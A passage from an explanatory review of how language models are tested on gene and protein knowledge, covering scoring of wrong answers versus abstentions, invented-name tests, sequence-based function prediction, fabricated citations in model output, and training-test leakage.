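They also built SeqSnap, a version of GPT-4o connected to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). It answered every question correctly on both SNP tasks and on retrieving DNA sequences from their coordinates. It also matched 92 per cent of human DNA fragments to the right chromosome, a task on which models without such a connection scored close to zero or declined to answer. SeqSnap had the best overall score but did badly at converting Ensembl identifiers, where only ChatGPT with web access reached high accuracy. The published workflow describes sending alignments, SNP queries and sequence requests to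 NCBI, but not gene identifiers, so a database connection evidently helps only with the questions that the software sends to it.

Models often admitted that they could not align DNA, but rarely admitted that they could not convert an identifier. Perhaps this is because aligning a long string of DNA looks like a task that needs a tool, while converting an identifier looks like a matter of recall.

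### What a wrong answer should cost

For the overall ranking, Shang and colleagues gave −1 for a wholly wrong answer and 0 when a model admitted that it could not answer or failed to understand the question. An invented example shows how much this matters. Two models each face 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score with −1 for wrong | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
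| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 60 per cent |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 83 per cent |

A answers 60% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly, while B answers 50% correctly and 10% wrongly. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, A averages 0.60 − 0.40c points per question and B averages 0.50 − 0.10c, so B scores higher when c is more than a third of a point.

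That figure matches the guessing threshold in the previous section. If the models do equally well on the 60 questions that B answered, then 10 of A's other 40 answers are right and 30 are wrong. Guesses that are right a quarter of the time break even at a penalty of one third.

The right penalty depends on how the answers are used. A researcher who looks up every answer in UniProt anyway loses a minute on each wrong one and might prefer A. Someone who loads the answers into a database without reading them should prefer B, and might want a penalty well above 1.

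GeneTuring's partial credit weakens its −1 penalty for wrong answers. In the disease task, the score is the share of the recorded genes that the answer mentions, with no deduction for extra genes, so a model can avoid the −1 by listing every gene that might be relevant. In the alias task, the score is the number of symbols that appear in both the answer and the key, divided by the number that appear in either. Ten guesses that include the right symbol score 0.1, while a single wrong guess scores −1. On the yes-or-no tasks, random guessing averages zero, the same as abstaining. To count fabricated claims, a tester has to score each claim in an answer separately.

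### Newer models on similar questions

The versions of GPT-4o and Claude in this comparison date from May and June 2024, respectively, so the 99 per cent error rate doesn't show how current models perform. Later reruns of GeneTuring mostly test models with tools. *Beyond GeneGPT* (2025) connected open models to NCBI's services. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters converted all of the Ensembl identifiers it received, and a Llama model in the same system converted none. This test used only ten identifiers and measured tool use, not recall.

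Reruns of GeneTuring also change its scoring rules. *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) accepts more names for each species and gives partial credit according to how close a DNA fragment's start and end positions are to the correct ones, whereas Shang and colleagues scored only the chromosome. The same answer can therefore earn different scores in two papers that report GeneTuring results.

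For closed-book questions, *SciHorizon-GENE* has scores for several models from 2025. It covers eight kinds of question about human genes, and these are some of its results out of 100:

| Model | Chromosome location | Gene Ontology terms | Functional summary | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.5 | 43.2 | 35.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 35.5 | 36.2 | 58.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 38.1 | 39.2 | 37.4 | 57.0 |
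| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 17.6 | 37.4 | 56.1 |
| BioMistral-7B | 15.8 | 9.8 | 37.5 | 33.6 |

GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o at listing a gene's GO terms but slightly worse at naming its chromosome, so newer models had not improved at recalling every kind of fact.

Evidence from 2026 models is less direct. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) used questions that AI agents are supposed to answer by analysing biological data. With the data withheld, Claude and GPT-5.6 models still got 85 per cent right. When the researchers also hid the gene names, accuracy fell to 22 per cent for the Claude models and 20 per cent for the GPT models, excluding one question that the models could answer by recognising the study. Guessing among four options would get 25 per cent. These models evidently associate a great deal of information with gene names.

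### Little-studied genes and blank fields

*SciHorizon-GENE* draws on more than 540,000 questions about 190,000 human genes, which software generated from NCBI Gene, the Gene Ontology and PubMed. The researchers tested 27 models on a sample of 2,710 questions. Because models tend to favour options in certain positions, they repeated each multiple-choice question, once with the right option in each position, for a total of 9,010 trials per model. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so most of the 190,000 entries have no corresponding protein, and anyone reusing the questions to test knowledge of proteins would need to filter them.

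Models did substantially worse on genes whose symbols begin with LOC. These symbols are placeholders for predicted genes that have no proper name yet, and few papers mention these genes. The researchers point out that a LOC symbol also lacks the clues a descriptive name provides. The comparison can't separate the effect of having few papers from the effect of an uninformative name. A tester could separate them by comparing well-studied and little-studied genes with equally descriptive names, or by asking about the same gene under different identifiers.

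Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same molecule, Different Knowledge*, asked seven open models what each of 896 drugs treats. They identified each drug by its common name, its SMILES string (a line of characters that describes the chemical structure), or both. Qwen2-72B was right 43.5 per cent of the time with the name, 0.9 per cent with the string, and 42.5 per cent with both.

The models' failure to recognise the molecule doesn't fully explain the gap. One chemistry model could write the correct name for 62 of the drugs when given only the string. When asked what those 62 drugs treat, it answered correctly for 40.3 per cent when given the name and 3.2 per cent when given the string. Likewise, a model that answers wrongly about an accession or a LOC symbol might be able to retrieve the correct fact under another name.

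The "no right answer" questions in *SciHorizon-GENE* come from empty database fields, and choosing any other option counts as a hallucination. As in UniProt, an empty field doesn't prove that no answer exists, since a human gene with no recorded chromosome must still lie somewhere in the genome. The questions measure whether a model can tell that the database has no entry, which is useful but isn't the same as knowing that a fact is unknown.

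Work on bacteria by Münch and colleagues gives some idea of how often a real answer exists where the reference data are blank. They had models fill in missing traits, then used an AI agent with web search to check a sample of 45 answers against the literature. Among the answers for which the model had claimed extensive knowledge, 26 had a clear result, and the literature supported 21 of those. A benchmark that treated blanks as "no right answer" would have marked those 21 as hallucinations. With so few cases, the true share of supported answers could be anywhere from about 62 to 91 per cent.

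*Gene Set Summarization using Large Language Models* reports a similar result for GO terms. The researchers examined every term that GPT-3.5 had given without support in the annotations, and found all of them reasonably valid. Some were obsolete, and others confused taking part in a process with regulating it. But the check was lenient, because a term passed if it described any one gene in the group.

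*SciHorizon-GENE* reports precision and recall on questions with several right answers, such as a gene's synonyms or the proteins related to it. Precision is the share of a model's selections that are in the answer key, and recall is the share of the key that the model selected. Precision was almost always higher than recall, so models left out true answers more often than they added false ones. However, the models chose from listed options and could not invent answers, so the balance could be quite different in free text.

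### Scores that penalise true answers

In *SciHorizon-GENE*, giving models relevant PubMed abstracts did not help them name a gene's GO terms. Average precision stayed about the same, recall fell, and the models produced more terms that the benchmark counts as hallucinated.

The scoring rule may explain the rise in hallucinations. Software tries to match each term in an answer to an official GO term and counts any term it can't match as a hallucination. A model that has just read an abstract may well borrow the abstract's wording, and a true description in a biologist's own words fails the match. The rise therefore shows that models strayed further from the official vocabulary, but someone would have to read the unmatched terms to find out whether the models also made more false claims. The fall in recall is a problem for anyone who needs standard GO terms.

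The benchmark's functional summaries have a related problem. Their score is the average of three measures:

- ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words that the answer shares, in order, with NCBI's summary of the gene
- BERTScore, which compares the two texts' meanings through numerical representations of their words
- fluency, which depends only on how predictable the wording is.

The researchers give the example of SHOC2, a protein in a growth-signalling pathway. NCBI's reference summary describes SHOC2 as a possible scaffold linking the protein RAS to later steps in the pathway. When given abstracts, GPT-4o added that SHOC2 forms a complex with the enzyme PP1c, which removes an inhibiting phosphate group from RAF proteins. The abstracts support this addition, which explains the mechanism better than the reference does, but GPT-4o's ROUGE-L score fell by 18 per cent. Claude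 4.5 Sonnet's score fell by 45 per cent, from 0.370 to 0.204, although its answer was barely longer.

A false addition would have lowered the score in much the same way, so the score can't distinguish useful detail from invention. A third of the score is for fluency, and a false summary that reads smoothly can still earn all of that third. In the table above, BioMistral-7B, a small biomedical model, beats GPT-5 on functional summaries but scores less than a quarter as much on GO terms. The functional summary column is a poor basis for choosing a model to describe proteins.

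The five biomedical models in the benchmark did poorly, averaging from 27.7 to 41.3. The researchers suggest that this is because papers and clinical notes contain few of the structured details that the questions require. MedGemma-27B averaged 41.3, against 47.8 for Gemma 3 27B, a general model of the same size. These averages are not directly comparable, because Gemma has no score for GO terms, a hard task that lowers MedGemma's average. On the seven tasks they share, MedGemma averages 44.9, which cuts the gap from 6.4 points to 2.9.

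### Recalling links between proteins

Many questions about a protein's function are about its connections, such as what activates it and what it acts on. Tewari, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, tested whether GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could recall such links. They checked the models' answers against three signalling networks (maps of which molecules stimulate or inhibit which others) that researchers had compiled by hand from the literature. One network covers the enlargement of heart muscle cells, another fibroblasts (cells that build connective tissue), and the third heart cells' response to stretching.

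The researchers gave each model the list of genes in a network and asked for direct interactions among them, 20 genes at a time. They repeated this ten times for each model and network. The models recovered between 24 and 65 per cent of the curated links. They did well on textbook connections, such as the growth factor EGF binding to its receptor, and on pathways that many kinds of cell share. They did worse on later steps specific to a cell type, such as which genes a heart muscle cell switches on as it grows.

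A model that recalls the general pathway but misses details specific to one tissue may still give a plausible answer. When the researchers built simulations from the recovered heart-cell links, the simulations correctly predicted only 6 to 33 per cent of 114 experimental results, compared with 95 per cent for the hand-built network. A network with half its links can be nearly useless if the missing ones lie between the signal and the response.

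The models recalled more of the central metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*, getting 64 to 91 per cent of 66 reactions. Tewari and colleagues suggest this may be because so much has been written about *E. coli*, and they expect worse results for less-studied organisms.

The percentages measure recall, which a model could raise by listing more links. Overall accuracy wouldn't show this. The heart network has 106 nodes and 11,236 possible directed links, of which only 191 are in the key, so a program that proposed no links would be 98 per cent accurate. Precision is more informative, and Gemini's was generally substantially higher than that of the other two models. Some links outside the key may still be correct, since Tewari and colleagues note that researchers may have discovered them after the networks were compiled.

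The prompt gives little information about hallucination because it did not let models abstain. It called for "more than 0" interactions and for "plausible" ones, though also for support in the literature, so a model that complied had to produce a link whether or not it knew one. Repeating the prompt did bring out more knowledge. Across all three models and all ten runs, 158 of the 191 heart links appeared in at least one answer.

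### Invented names

A tester who asks about an invented gene or protein name needs no answer key, because any specific claim the reply makes about it is false. The test also avoids the problem of blank fields, as long as no real gene or protein has that name.

The rates in the previous section depend on how Münch and colleagues designed their test with made-up bacteria. Besides the half-real names, the set has fifty pairs of English words and fifty pairs of Latin-looking words, so a tester can see whether a model claims to know only the realistic names. The models rated their own knowledge as limited, moderate or extensive rather than describing the bacteria, and only two of the three prompt versions allowed the reply "NA".

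The wording of the prompt made a large difference to weaker models' results. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model claimed knowledge of 98 per cent of the names with the briefest prompt, which had no "NA" option, and of 74 per cent with the most detailed one. The hallucination rate also depends on which answers count as errors. According to the project's web page, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, the worst models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge of about 65 per cent of the names. The 92 per cent figure in the previous section also counts claims of "limited" knowledge as hallucinations.

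*HalluLens* (2025) includes invented medicines, made by mixing words from real product names and checked against a list of 250,000 drugs. Its developers also had language models invent businesses, events and products, then searched the web for each name. Because a model can often identify its own inventions as fake, they used two models to propose names and another to combine them. *HalluLens* measures the false acceptance rate, the share of invented things that a model treats as real.

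Jung and Gonen (2026) built the largest set for *PhantomBench* by recombining parts of real terms into 62,411 new ones. Nearly half are medical, such as "levamisole dermatitis". They kept a term only if it never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models either whether the thing exists or a question that assumes it does, such as what it means or where it was discovered.

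Gemini 3.6 Flash, a 2026 model, wrongly accepted about 6 per cent of invented terms when asked whether they exist, but explained 42 per cent when asked what they mean. An ordinary question about a protein is also worded as if the protein exists, so asking a model "How much do you know about this?", as in the bacteria test, probably understates how often it would invent an answer to an ordinary question.

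Larger models didn't always hallucinate less. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters explained 51 per cent of the invented terms, compared with 26 per cent for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Biomedical training had mixed effects. MedGemma's average hallucination rate on medical terms was 47 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the general Gemma model, but BioMistral's was 76 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the Mistral model it came from.

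Jung and Gonen also ran checks that a tester should copy. They asked about common real terms, and some of the models that most often declined invented terms also declined more of the real ones. A model that declines everything would pass a test made only of invented names. They also read 64 of the replies counted as abstentions, and 17 per cent contained a false statement about something else. Some models answered about a similar real term without saying so, for example by treating "deathinducing excitation" as the death-inducing signalling complex, a real group of proteins. A model given an invented gene symbol might likewise answer about the most similar real gene, and a scorer who doesn't look for this could record a fabricated function when the model had described the wrong gene.

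None of these sets consists of gene or protein names. To make one that does, a tester could combine a real family's prefix with a number that no member has, invent symbols with no familiar prefix, and misspell some real ones. The tester should check each symbol against official symbols, former symbols and aliases in every species, because an apparently new symbol may well be an old name for something. The tester should then ask ordinary questions, such as "What does this protein do?", with real and invented names mixed together.

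Invented names are a reasonable stand-in for rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, Jung and Gonen found that abstention rates on invented terms had a correlation of 0.78 with rates on rare real terms, but only 0.31 with rates on common real terms. Unlike questions about invented proteins, however, questions about rare ones usually have some true answer.

Real genes about which nothing is known make a harder test, because a model cannot tell from the name that it should decline. *Affinage* (2026) describes a system that writes accounts of genes from published papers, and its tests include 20 genes whose literature establishes no real mechanism. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an account of 19 of them, while Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 each wrote only one. The models were given papers, so this tests their judgement of evidence rather than their recall. One error in 20 genes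 is also compatible with a true error rate as high as 25 per cent.

### Choices for a tester

A random sample of genes and a sample of genes that people ask about can give very different results. It is better to group genes by the number of papers about them, draw a fixed number from each group and report each group's results separately. If a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly for well-studied proteins and 40 per cent for obscure ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives 65 per cent. A laboratory that asks about obscure proteins nine times out of ten would see 45 per cent.

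The questions should include the species. The answer key should use annotations with experimental evidence codes where possible, because otherwise the test partly measures agreement with automatic annotation. Asking about some proteins by symbol, full name and accession would show how much the model's answers depend on the identifier.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but they include the right answer, so a model can reach it by elimination. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, the researchers deleted the data for the correct gene, and the agents still chose it by ruling out the other three options. Guessing also inflates scores. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score 62.5 per cent on average. Free-text questions are closer to ordinary use and are the only format in which a model can invent an answer, but people or another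 model must score the replies. Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash as their judge, after checking it against four people on 120 replies. Judging whether a reply abstains is much easier than judging whether a description of a protein is true, so biologists need to check the scoring separately in a test of protein function.

A model can give different answers when asked the same question more than once. *SciHorizon-GENE* used a temperature of 0, a setting that makes a model pick the most probable token each time, while Tewari and colleagues used 1.0, which lets answers vary. A test should use the same setting as the model's users will, and repeat each question if that setting allows variation. Repeating questions is not a substitute for testing more proteins. If a model is always right or always wrong on a given question, three answers to each of 100 questions give no more information about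 its accuracy than one answer to each.

The number of different questions limits what a score can show. If a model gets 60 of 100 right, its true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be from 50 to 69 per cent. A model that gets ten out of ten, as in the Qwen result above, could still have a true accuracy as low as 69 per cent. If a model makes no errors in n questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A tester who wants to show that a model invents functions for fewer than 1 per cent of made-up proteins therefore needs about 300 names and no failures.

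Two models should answer the same questions, and the comparison should use the questions that only one of them gets right. Suppose the first model gets 60 of 100 right and the second gets 52. If the first got 8 questions right that the second missed, and the second got none right that the first missed, two equally good models would show a gap this one-sided by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. If the first alone got 28 questions right and the second alone got 20, equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 30 per cent of the time.

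## Testing what a model infers from an amino-acid sequence

When a question gives only a protein's sequence, such as MAIKLIVGLANPGAEYAATRHNAG, a model has to work out the protein's family before it can use what it learned from papers. It usually identifies the family from a short pattern or a general resemblance, then recalls what members of that family do. It can fail at either step, by choosing the wrong family or by attributing one member's function to another.

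Some facts about a protein leave clear traces in its sequence. Proteins that cross a membrane usually contain long stretches of water-repelling amino acids, and enzymes of one family tend to share the few amino acids that carry out the reaction. Other facts leave little or no trace, such as the species when a protein is almost identical in pigs and humans.

General language models also aren't designed to read sequences. The software that cuts text into tokens may merge two neighbouring amino acids in one place and separate the same two in another. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko put spaces between the letters to make each amino acid roughly one token. A model may also mistake the letters for words. *LiveProteinBench* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes an answer in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the right option but treated "mentions" of ATP and ADP in the sequence as a sign that the protein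 uses ATP, the cell's energy carrier. In a sequence, the letters ADP stand for alanine, aspartate and proline.

A sequence-based question can also test recall instead of inference. Databases store sequences next to names and descriptions, so a model trained on an entry might recognise the whole sequence. Testers try to prevent this by using newly released proteins, altered sequences, or proteins unlike those in the training data.

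### Choosing from four answers

Rong and colleagues wrote 1,797 multiple-choice questions about proteins that UniProt first released after 1 January 2025, using annotations with experimental support. The questions cover 12 tasks and have four options each, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. Models that can read images also received six views of the protein's shape, as predicted by the program AlphaFold. These are some of the results, in per cent:

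| Task | Questions | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-32B | BioMedGPT-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active site | 146 | 84.9 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 21.9 |
| Reaction catalysed | 200 | 79.5 | 66.5 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Molecular function | 195 | 75.9 | 52.8 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Membrane-crossing parts | 134 | 75.4 | 72.4 | 68.7 | 26.9 |
| Location in the cell | 196 | 74.0 | 53.6 | 55.6 | 43.9 |
| Biological process | 193 | 68.9 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
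| Position of a motif | 52 | 61.5 | 23.1 | 38.5 | 11.5 |
| Cofactor | 186 | 57.5 | 58.1 | 34.4 | 32.3 |
| Best pH | 54 | 46.3 | 35.2 | 37.0 | 22.2 |
| Pathway | 200 | 30.5 | 29.0 | 13.0 | 29.0 |
| EC number | 200 | 24.0 | 23.0 | 31.0 | 22.5 |
| Heat or cold adaptation | 41 | 17.1 | 22.0 | 17.1 | 19.5 |
| All questions | 1,797 | 60.7 | 47.6 | 40.2 | 31.8 |

GPT-5 did best on questions that can be answered from a particular stretch of the sequence. On the 41 questions about heat or cold adaptation, all 17 models scored within the range that guessing could easily produce on so few questions, about 12 to 39 per cent.

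The EC number scores are harder to understand. All 17 models scored between 17 and 31 per cent, about what guessing would produce. Rong and colleagues suggest that choosing an EC number requires a grasp of how catalysis unfolds. But an EC number classifies an enzyme's reaction, and GPT-5 picked the right reaction 79.5 per cent of the time. The options in their printed examples span several classes of reaction, so a model that recognised the reaction could often rule some out.

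Some pathway scores are lower than guessing would produce, such as 8.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Errors in the answer key or misleading wrong options could explain this. The enzyme and pathway questions need checking before anyone uses them to judge what models know about these subjects.

Some answers also relied on elimination. In one example, the right answer was the reaction of peptidyl-tRNA hydrolase, an enzyme that releases transfer RNA from unfinished protein chains. The model cited a pattern typical of that enzyme's family, but it also ruled out two of the other enzymes because they would be about 500 amino acids long, far longer than the given protein. GPT-5 does much worse without options to choose from. When Liu and colleagues gave it only the sequences of 1,057 Swiss-Prot entries first released in 2025, it got 24.1 per cent right on protein family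 and 18.4 per cent on enzyme information.

The three specialised biological models, with 8 to 17 billion parameters, averaged 23, 24 and 32 per cent. Their scores were low partly because of the answer format. Rong and colleagues asked for some reasoning followed by a single letter, but Evolla and BioMedGPT-R1 almost never used this format. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the third model, EvoLlama, use it nearly every time and raised its accuracy from 24 to 30 per cent. Qwen3-8B, a general model of about the same size, averaged 39 per cent, so neither format nor size fully explains the gap.

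Of eight models that answered with and without the structure images, four scored higher with them and four scored lower. GPT-5 hardly changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 4 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4. In one case Claude correctly recognised an aldo-keto reductase from its sequence, but when it also had the images it described a "kinase-like fold" and chose a protein kinase.

Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3-32B's average from 35 to 40 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on the separate tasks average 47.6 per cent with reasoning and 45.7 per cent without, but these figures don't match the printed averages, which are lower with reasoning than without.

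As a multiple-choice test with no option to abstain, the benchmark doesn't measure hallucination directly.

### Newer models and altered sequences

Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, tested Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Neon and the older Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, they altered a single amino acid. An estimated 5 to 15 per cent of proteins in enzyme families have kept the family's shape but lost its activity. A model that recognises only the family will wrongly call these proteins active enzymes.

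The test used 20 kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. The researchers replaced an aspartate required for the reaction in each kinase, and asked the models whether the original and altered proteins were active. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Neon classified all 20 original kinases as active and none of the 20 altered ones.

A model could pass this test by calling every altered sequence inactive. The researchers therefore made 58 decoys with the same kind of change at a position with no known role. The set with these decoys also included other enzymes. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 called all 58 decoys active, but of the 58 proteins with a change at a catalytic position, Fable 5.2 called only 3 active and Opus 5.5 only 8. Opus 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, called 50 decoys and 45 catalytic mutants active, so it barely distinguished between them. The researchers didn't test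 Neon on the decoys.

When the newer models did call a catalytic mutant active, they sometimes named a different residue as the catalytic one. In one enzyme, the researchers changed the glutamate at position 318, and both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 said the catalytic residue was the glutamate at position 317. Nobody measured the mutants' activity, so these answers aren't proven errors, but no evidence supports the models' choice of residue.

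A model also can't determine whether a protein is active just by reading its catalytic residues. The three newer models called the worm protein kin-32 active because all the expected residues are present, but a laboratory assay had found no activity. They agreed with Swiss-Prot that two plant kinases, RLK902 and RKL1, are inactive, although both attached phosphate groups to themselves in a published experiment. UniProt may give the wrong position for a catalytic residue of the enzyme YrfG. It lists position 9, but the models chose position 16, and a comparison with seven experimentally studied relatives strongly favours 16.

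A model that assigns a shuffled sequence to a protein family is almost certainly wrong, so shuffled sequences can test for hallucination as invented names do in name-based tests. Mungall and Joachimiak shuffled the amino-acid sequences of 60 proteins and asked models which families in Pfam, a database of protein families, the shuffled sequences matched. Opus 5.5 and Neon assigned none of them to a family, and Fable 5.2 assigned one. Opus 4.6 assigned 28 on a high reasoning setting but only 5 on a low one, though the two runs also differed in how the researchers called the model.

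Like the test with invented names, this test needs real proteins. Of 45 from bacteria and archaea, Fable 5.2 named a correct family for 39, Opus 5.5 for 35, Neon for 20 and Opus 4.6 for 7.

Naming a protein's function was harder. The researchers chose 12 proteins whose structures had recently become public and had no close match among earlier structures. Fable 5.2 named the function correctly for 5, Opus 5.5 for 4 and Neon for 2. Fable 5.2 called one enzyme a thiaminase, but that enzyme attaches a different chemical group. Both newer Claude models described a protease designed in a laboratory as a natural bacterial surface protein. The models stated these errors as confidently as their correct answers, but each model also abstained on at least 2 proteins.

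Twelve proteins are too few to rank the models. The researchers didn't run specialised tools on the same tests, and they can't rule out that some calls to Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 included extra context or tools.

### Writing a description from the sequence

Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko trained Ministral 3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, to write a protein's species and function from its amino-acid sequence. They downloaded 350,000 Swiss-Prot entries and kept those from the 34 best-represented organisms, with sequences of up to 700 amino acids and function comments of up to 850 characters. This left 72,873 entries. After further cleaning, they trained on 67,553 and held out 2,090 at random.

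They graded the model's descriptions of 1,444 held-out proteins, without explaining how they chose these from the 2,090. The grader was another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which compared each description with the Swiss-Prot comment and gave a score from 0 to 10. The mean was 2.72 and the median was 1. The published figures imply this distribution:

| Score | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6 per cent |
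| 1 | 14.0 per cent |
| 2–3 | 16.6 per cent |
| 4–6 | 6.9 per cent |
| 7–9 | 7.2 per cent |
| 10 | 12.7 per cent |

The mean is misleading because the model usually either reproduced the database comment almost exactly or described something else. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko compare this to retrieval: when a test protein resembles one from training, the model reproduces that protein's description, and otherwise it writes a plausible one that the sequence doesn't support.

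A score of 10 means the answer agrees with the reference, even if the reference contains little information. One of the example Swiss-Prot comments reads only "Odorant receptor," and the model received a 10 for writing the same two words.

The paper describes four types of error but gives no counts. The most common is a complete, consistent description of a different protein, as when the model described a phosphatase as a calcium sensor.

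In a second type of error, the model gets the main function right but adds unsupported details. For example, one human protein switches off signals by acting on G proteins, which relay messages inside cells. According to Swiss-Prot, it binds the G(i) and G(o) types. The model described the activity correctly but left out G(o) and added G(q). It was trained on detailed comments, so it wrote details whether or not it could infer them from the sequence.

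Vague descriptions are the least harmful error. The grading rules cap them at 3 points unless the reference is equally vague.

The last type is a bias towards common organisms, especially humans. The model named the right species for 40.4 per cent of proteins, but this was only weakly related to whether it got the function right. It got the right species and a function score of at least 7 for 8.7 per cent of proteins, close to the 8.0 per cent expected if the two were unrelated. Half of the descriptions that scored 10 named the wrong species.

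### Fabricated citations and missing abstentions

The model included a Swiss-Prot-style evidence code in 87.0 per cent of its descriptions, close to the 88.2 per cent of reference comments that have one. It cited at least one PubMed number in 31.3 per cent of descriptions, or about 450 of the 1,444. Of the descriptions with PubMed numbers, 96.9 per cent included at least one that was absent from the reference, and 3.5 per cent included at least one that the reference also had.

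Citations were unreliable even when the description of the protein was right. Among the descriptions that scored 10 and cited papers, 80.0 per cent had at least one PubMed number that wasn't in the reference. The few matches may come from papers cited in many related entries. For one mitochondrial ribosome protein, for example, the model gave one of the reference's two PubMed numbers and another that wasn't in the reference.

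Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko didn't look up each number missing from the reference, so some could in principle belong to other relevant papers. Any such match would come from memory or luck.

The evidence tags can also mislead readers. For a fruit-fly odour receptor, the model added that the protein is involved in responses to three chemicals, and tagged the description as based on experiments in two papers. The reference contains neither the chemicals nor the papers. The grader ignored the tags, as instructed, and gave the description 10 points. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko recommend removing evidence tags from training text and adding real citations afterwards by searching the literature.

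The training data also contained no examples of abstention. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko removed entries whose comment contained "uncharacterized" or "function unknown" before training, because they thought such entries would teach the model to be evasive. The prompt included an instruction to infer only what the sequence supports, but every training example stated a function, and the closest examples to an abstention were vague descriptions.

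The grading scale wouldn't have rewarded abstention either. An empty answer gets 0, the same as a completely wrong one, while an unrelated but plausible function gets 1. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive to guess in general benchmarks. Training the same model with the "function unknown" entries included, and grading abstentions separately, would show how much of the problem comes from leaving out those entries and scoring abstentions as wrong answers.

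The scores also don't measure how the model performs on proteins that nobody has studied, since every test protein had a curated description. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko expect it to do worse on truly new sequences.

### When test proteins resemble training proteins

A random split of Swiss-Prot leaves many test proteins with a close relative in the training set, often the same protein from another species. A model can then score well by repeating the relative's description. The Ministral study used a random split, so some of its high scores probably come from near-duplicates in the training set.

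Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding*, measured the problem in several widely used collections. For each test protein, they used the fast sequence-search program MMseqs2 to find the most similar training protein and copied its answer. In most tasks, the copied answer was exactly right for more than half of the test proteins, and in extreme cases for more than 95 per cent.

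They compared copying with models trained on the same data. The scores measure how far the wording of an answer overlaps with the reference, averaged over tasks or measures:

| Collection | Best trained model | Copying the nearest relative |
|---|---|---|
| Mol-Instructions | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| UniProtQA | 62.0 | 88.2 |
| Swiss-Prot and ProteinKG25 | 66.2 | 78.3 |

The best model scored slightly higher than the search on two of the four Mol-Instructions tasks. Copying also has an advantage under this kind of score because it reproduces the database's standard wording. Still, a model with billions of parameters was generally no better than a search that needs no training and runs on an ordinary processor.

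Copying worked less well when the researchers pooled the training data from all four Mol-Instructions tasks. The score for protein function fell from 60.2 to 40.0, and the score for general descriptions fell from 76.0 to 25.4. The nearest relative's entry may answer a different question from the user's, and copying can't adapt it.

An invented example shows how an overall score can hide a failure on new proteins. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 test proteins have a relative with the same function in the training set, and 200 don't:

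| | 800 with a useful relative | 200 without | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 760 right | 20 right | 78 per cent |
| Copying | 800 right | 0 right | 80 per cent |

The model is right 78 per cent of the time overall, but only 10 per cent of the time for a laboratory that studies unfamiliar proteins. Testers should therefore report the copying score next to the model's, and give separate results for proteins with and without close relatives.

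A stricter method is to group similar sequences into clusters and put each whole cluster in either the training set or the test set. Wu and colleagues did this, then moved any test protein whose nearest training relative had the same label into the training set. This guarantees that copying the nearest relative's label will score badly, so results on their test can't show that a model beats a sequence search in general.

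Testers usually don't know what a commercial model was trained on, so they rely on release dates instead. Rong and colleagues compared their 2025 proteins with proteins released in 2020, on five of the tasks that were hardest for models. GPT-5's average fell from 67 per cent on the older proteins to 38 per cent on the newer ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 65 to 36 per cent. They conclude that the models had memorised older entries.

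Memorisation is a likely cause, but the comparison probably exaggerates its effect. Choosing the tasks with the lowest 2025 scores makes a large gap more likely, and two of the five are the doubtful EC number and pathway tasks. However, the drop isn't confined to those two, as GPT-5's score on membrane-crossing parts fell from 95.5 to 75.4 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also warn that the sequences and facts in new database entries may have appeared elsewhere before a model's training. Mungall and Joachimiak found such a case among their 12 proteins. Fable 5.2 correctly suggested that a plant protein was "possibly a deubiquitinase", an enzyme that removes the marker protein ubiquitin, but a preprint had described the family eight months before the structure came out. *LiveProteinBench*'s description of its data as "contamination-free" is therefore too strong, and models trained since the benchmark's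 release may have seen the questions themselves.

Choosing test proteins by date doesn't exclude relatives of older proteins. The peptidyl-tRNA hydrolase question concerned a new entry from a well-known family, and a model could recognise the family without having seen that protein. Clustering by sequence similarity can keep close relatives from being split between the training and test sets, but a general model may have read about a test protein before it was trained on the new data.

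A test of how a model handles unfamiliar proteins should use proteins that became public after the model's training data ends and for which a search of an older Swiss-Prot release finds no close relatives. Few proteins will meet both conditions and also have experimental annotations, so the test will be small.

### Checking the score

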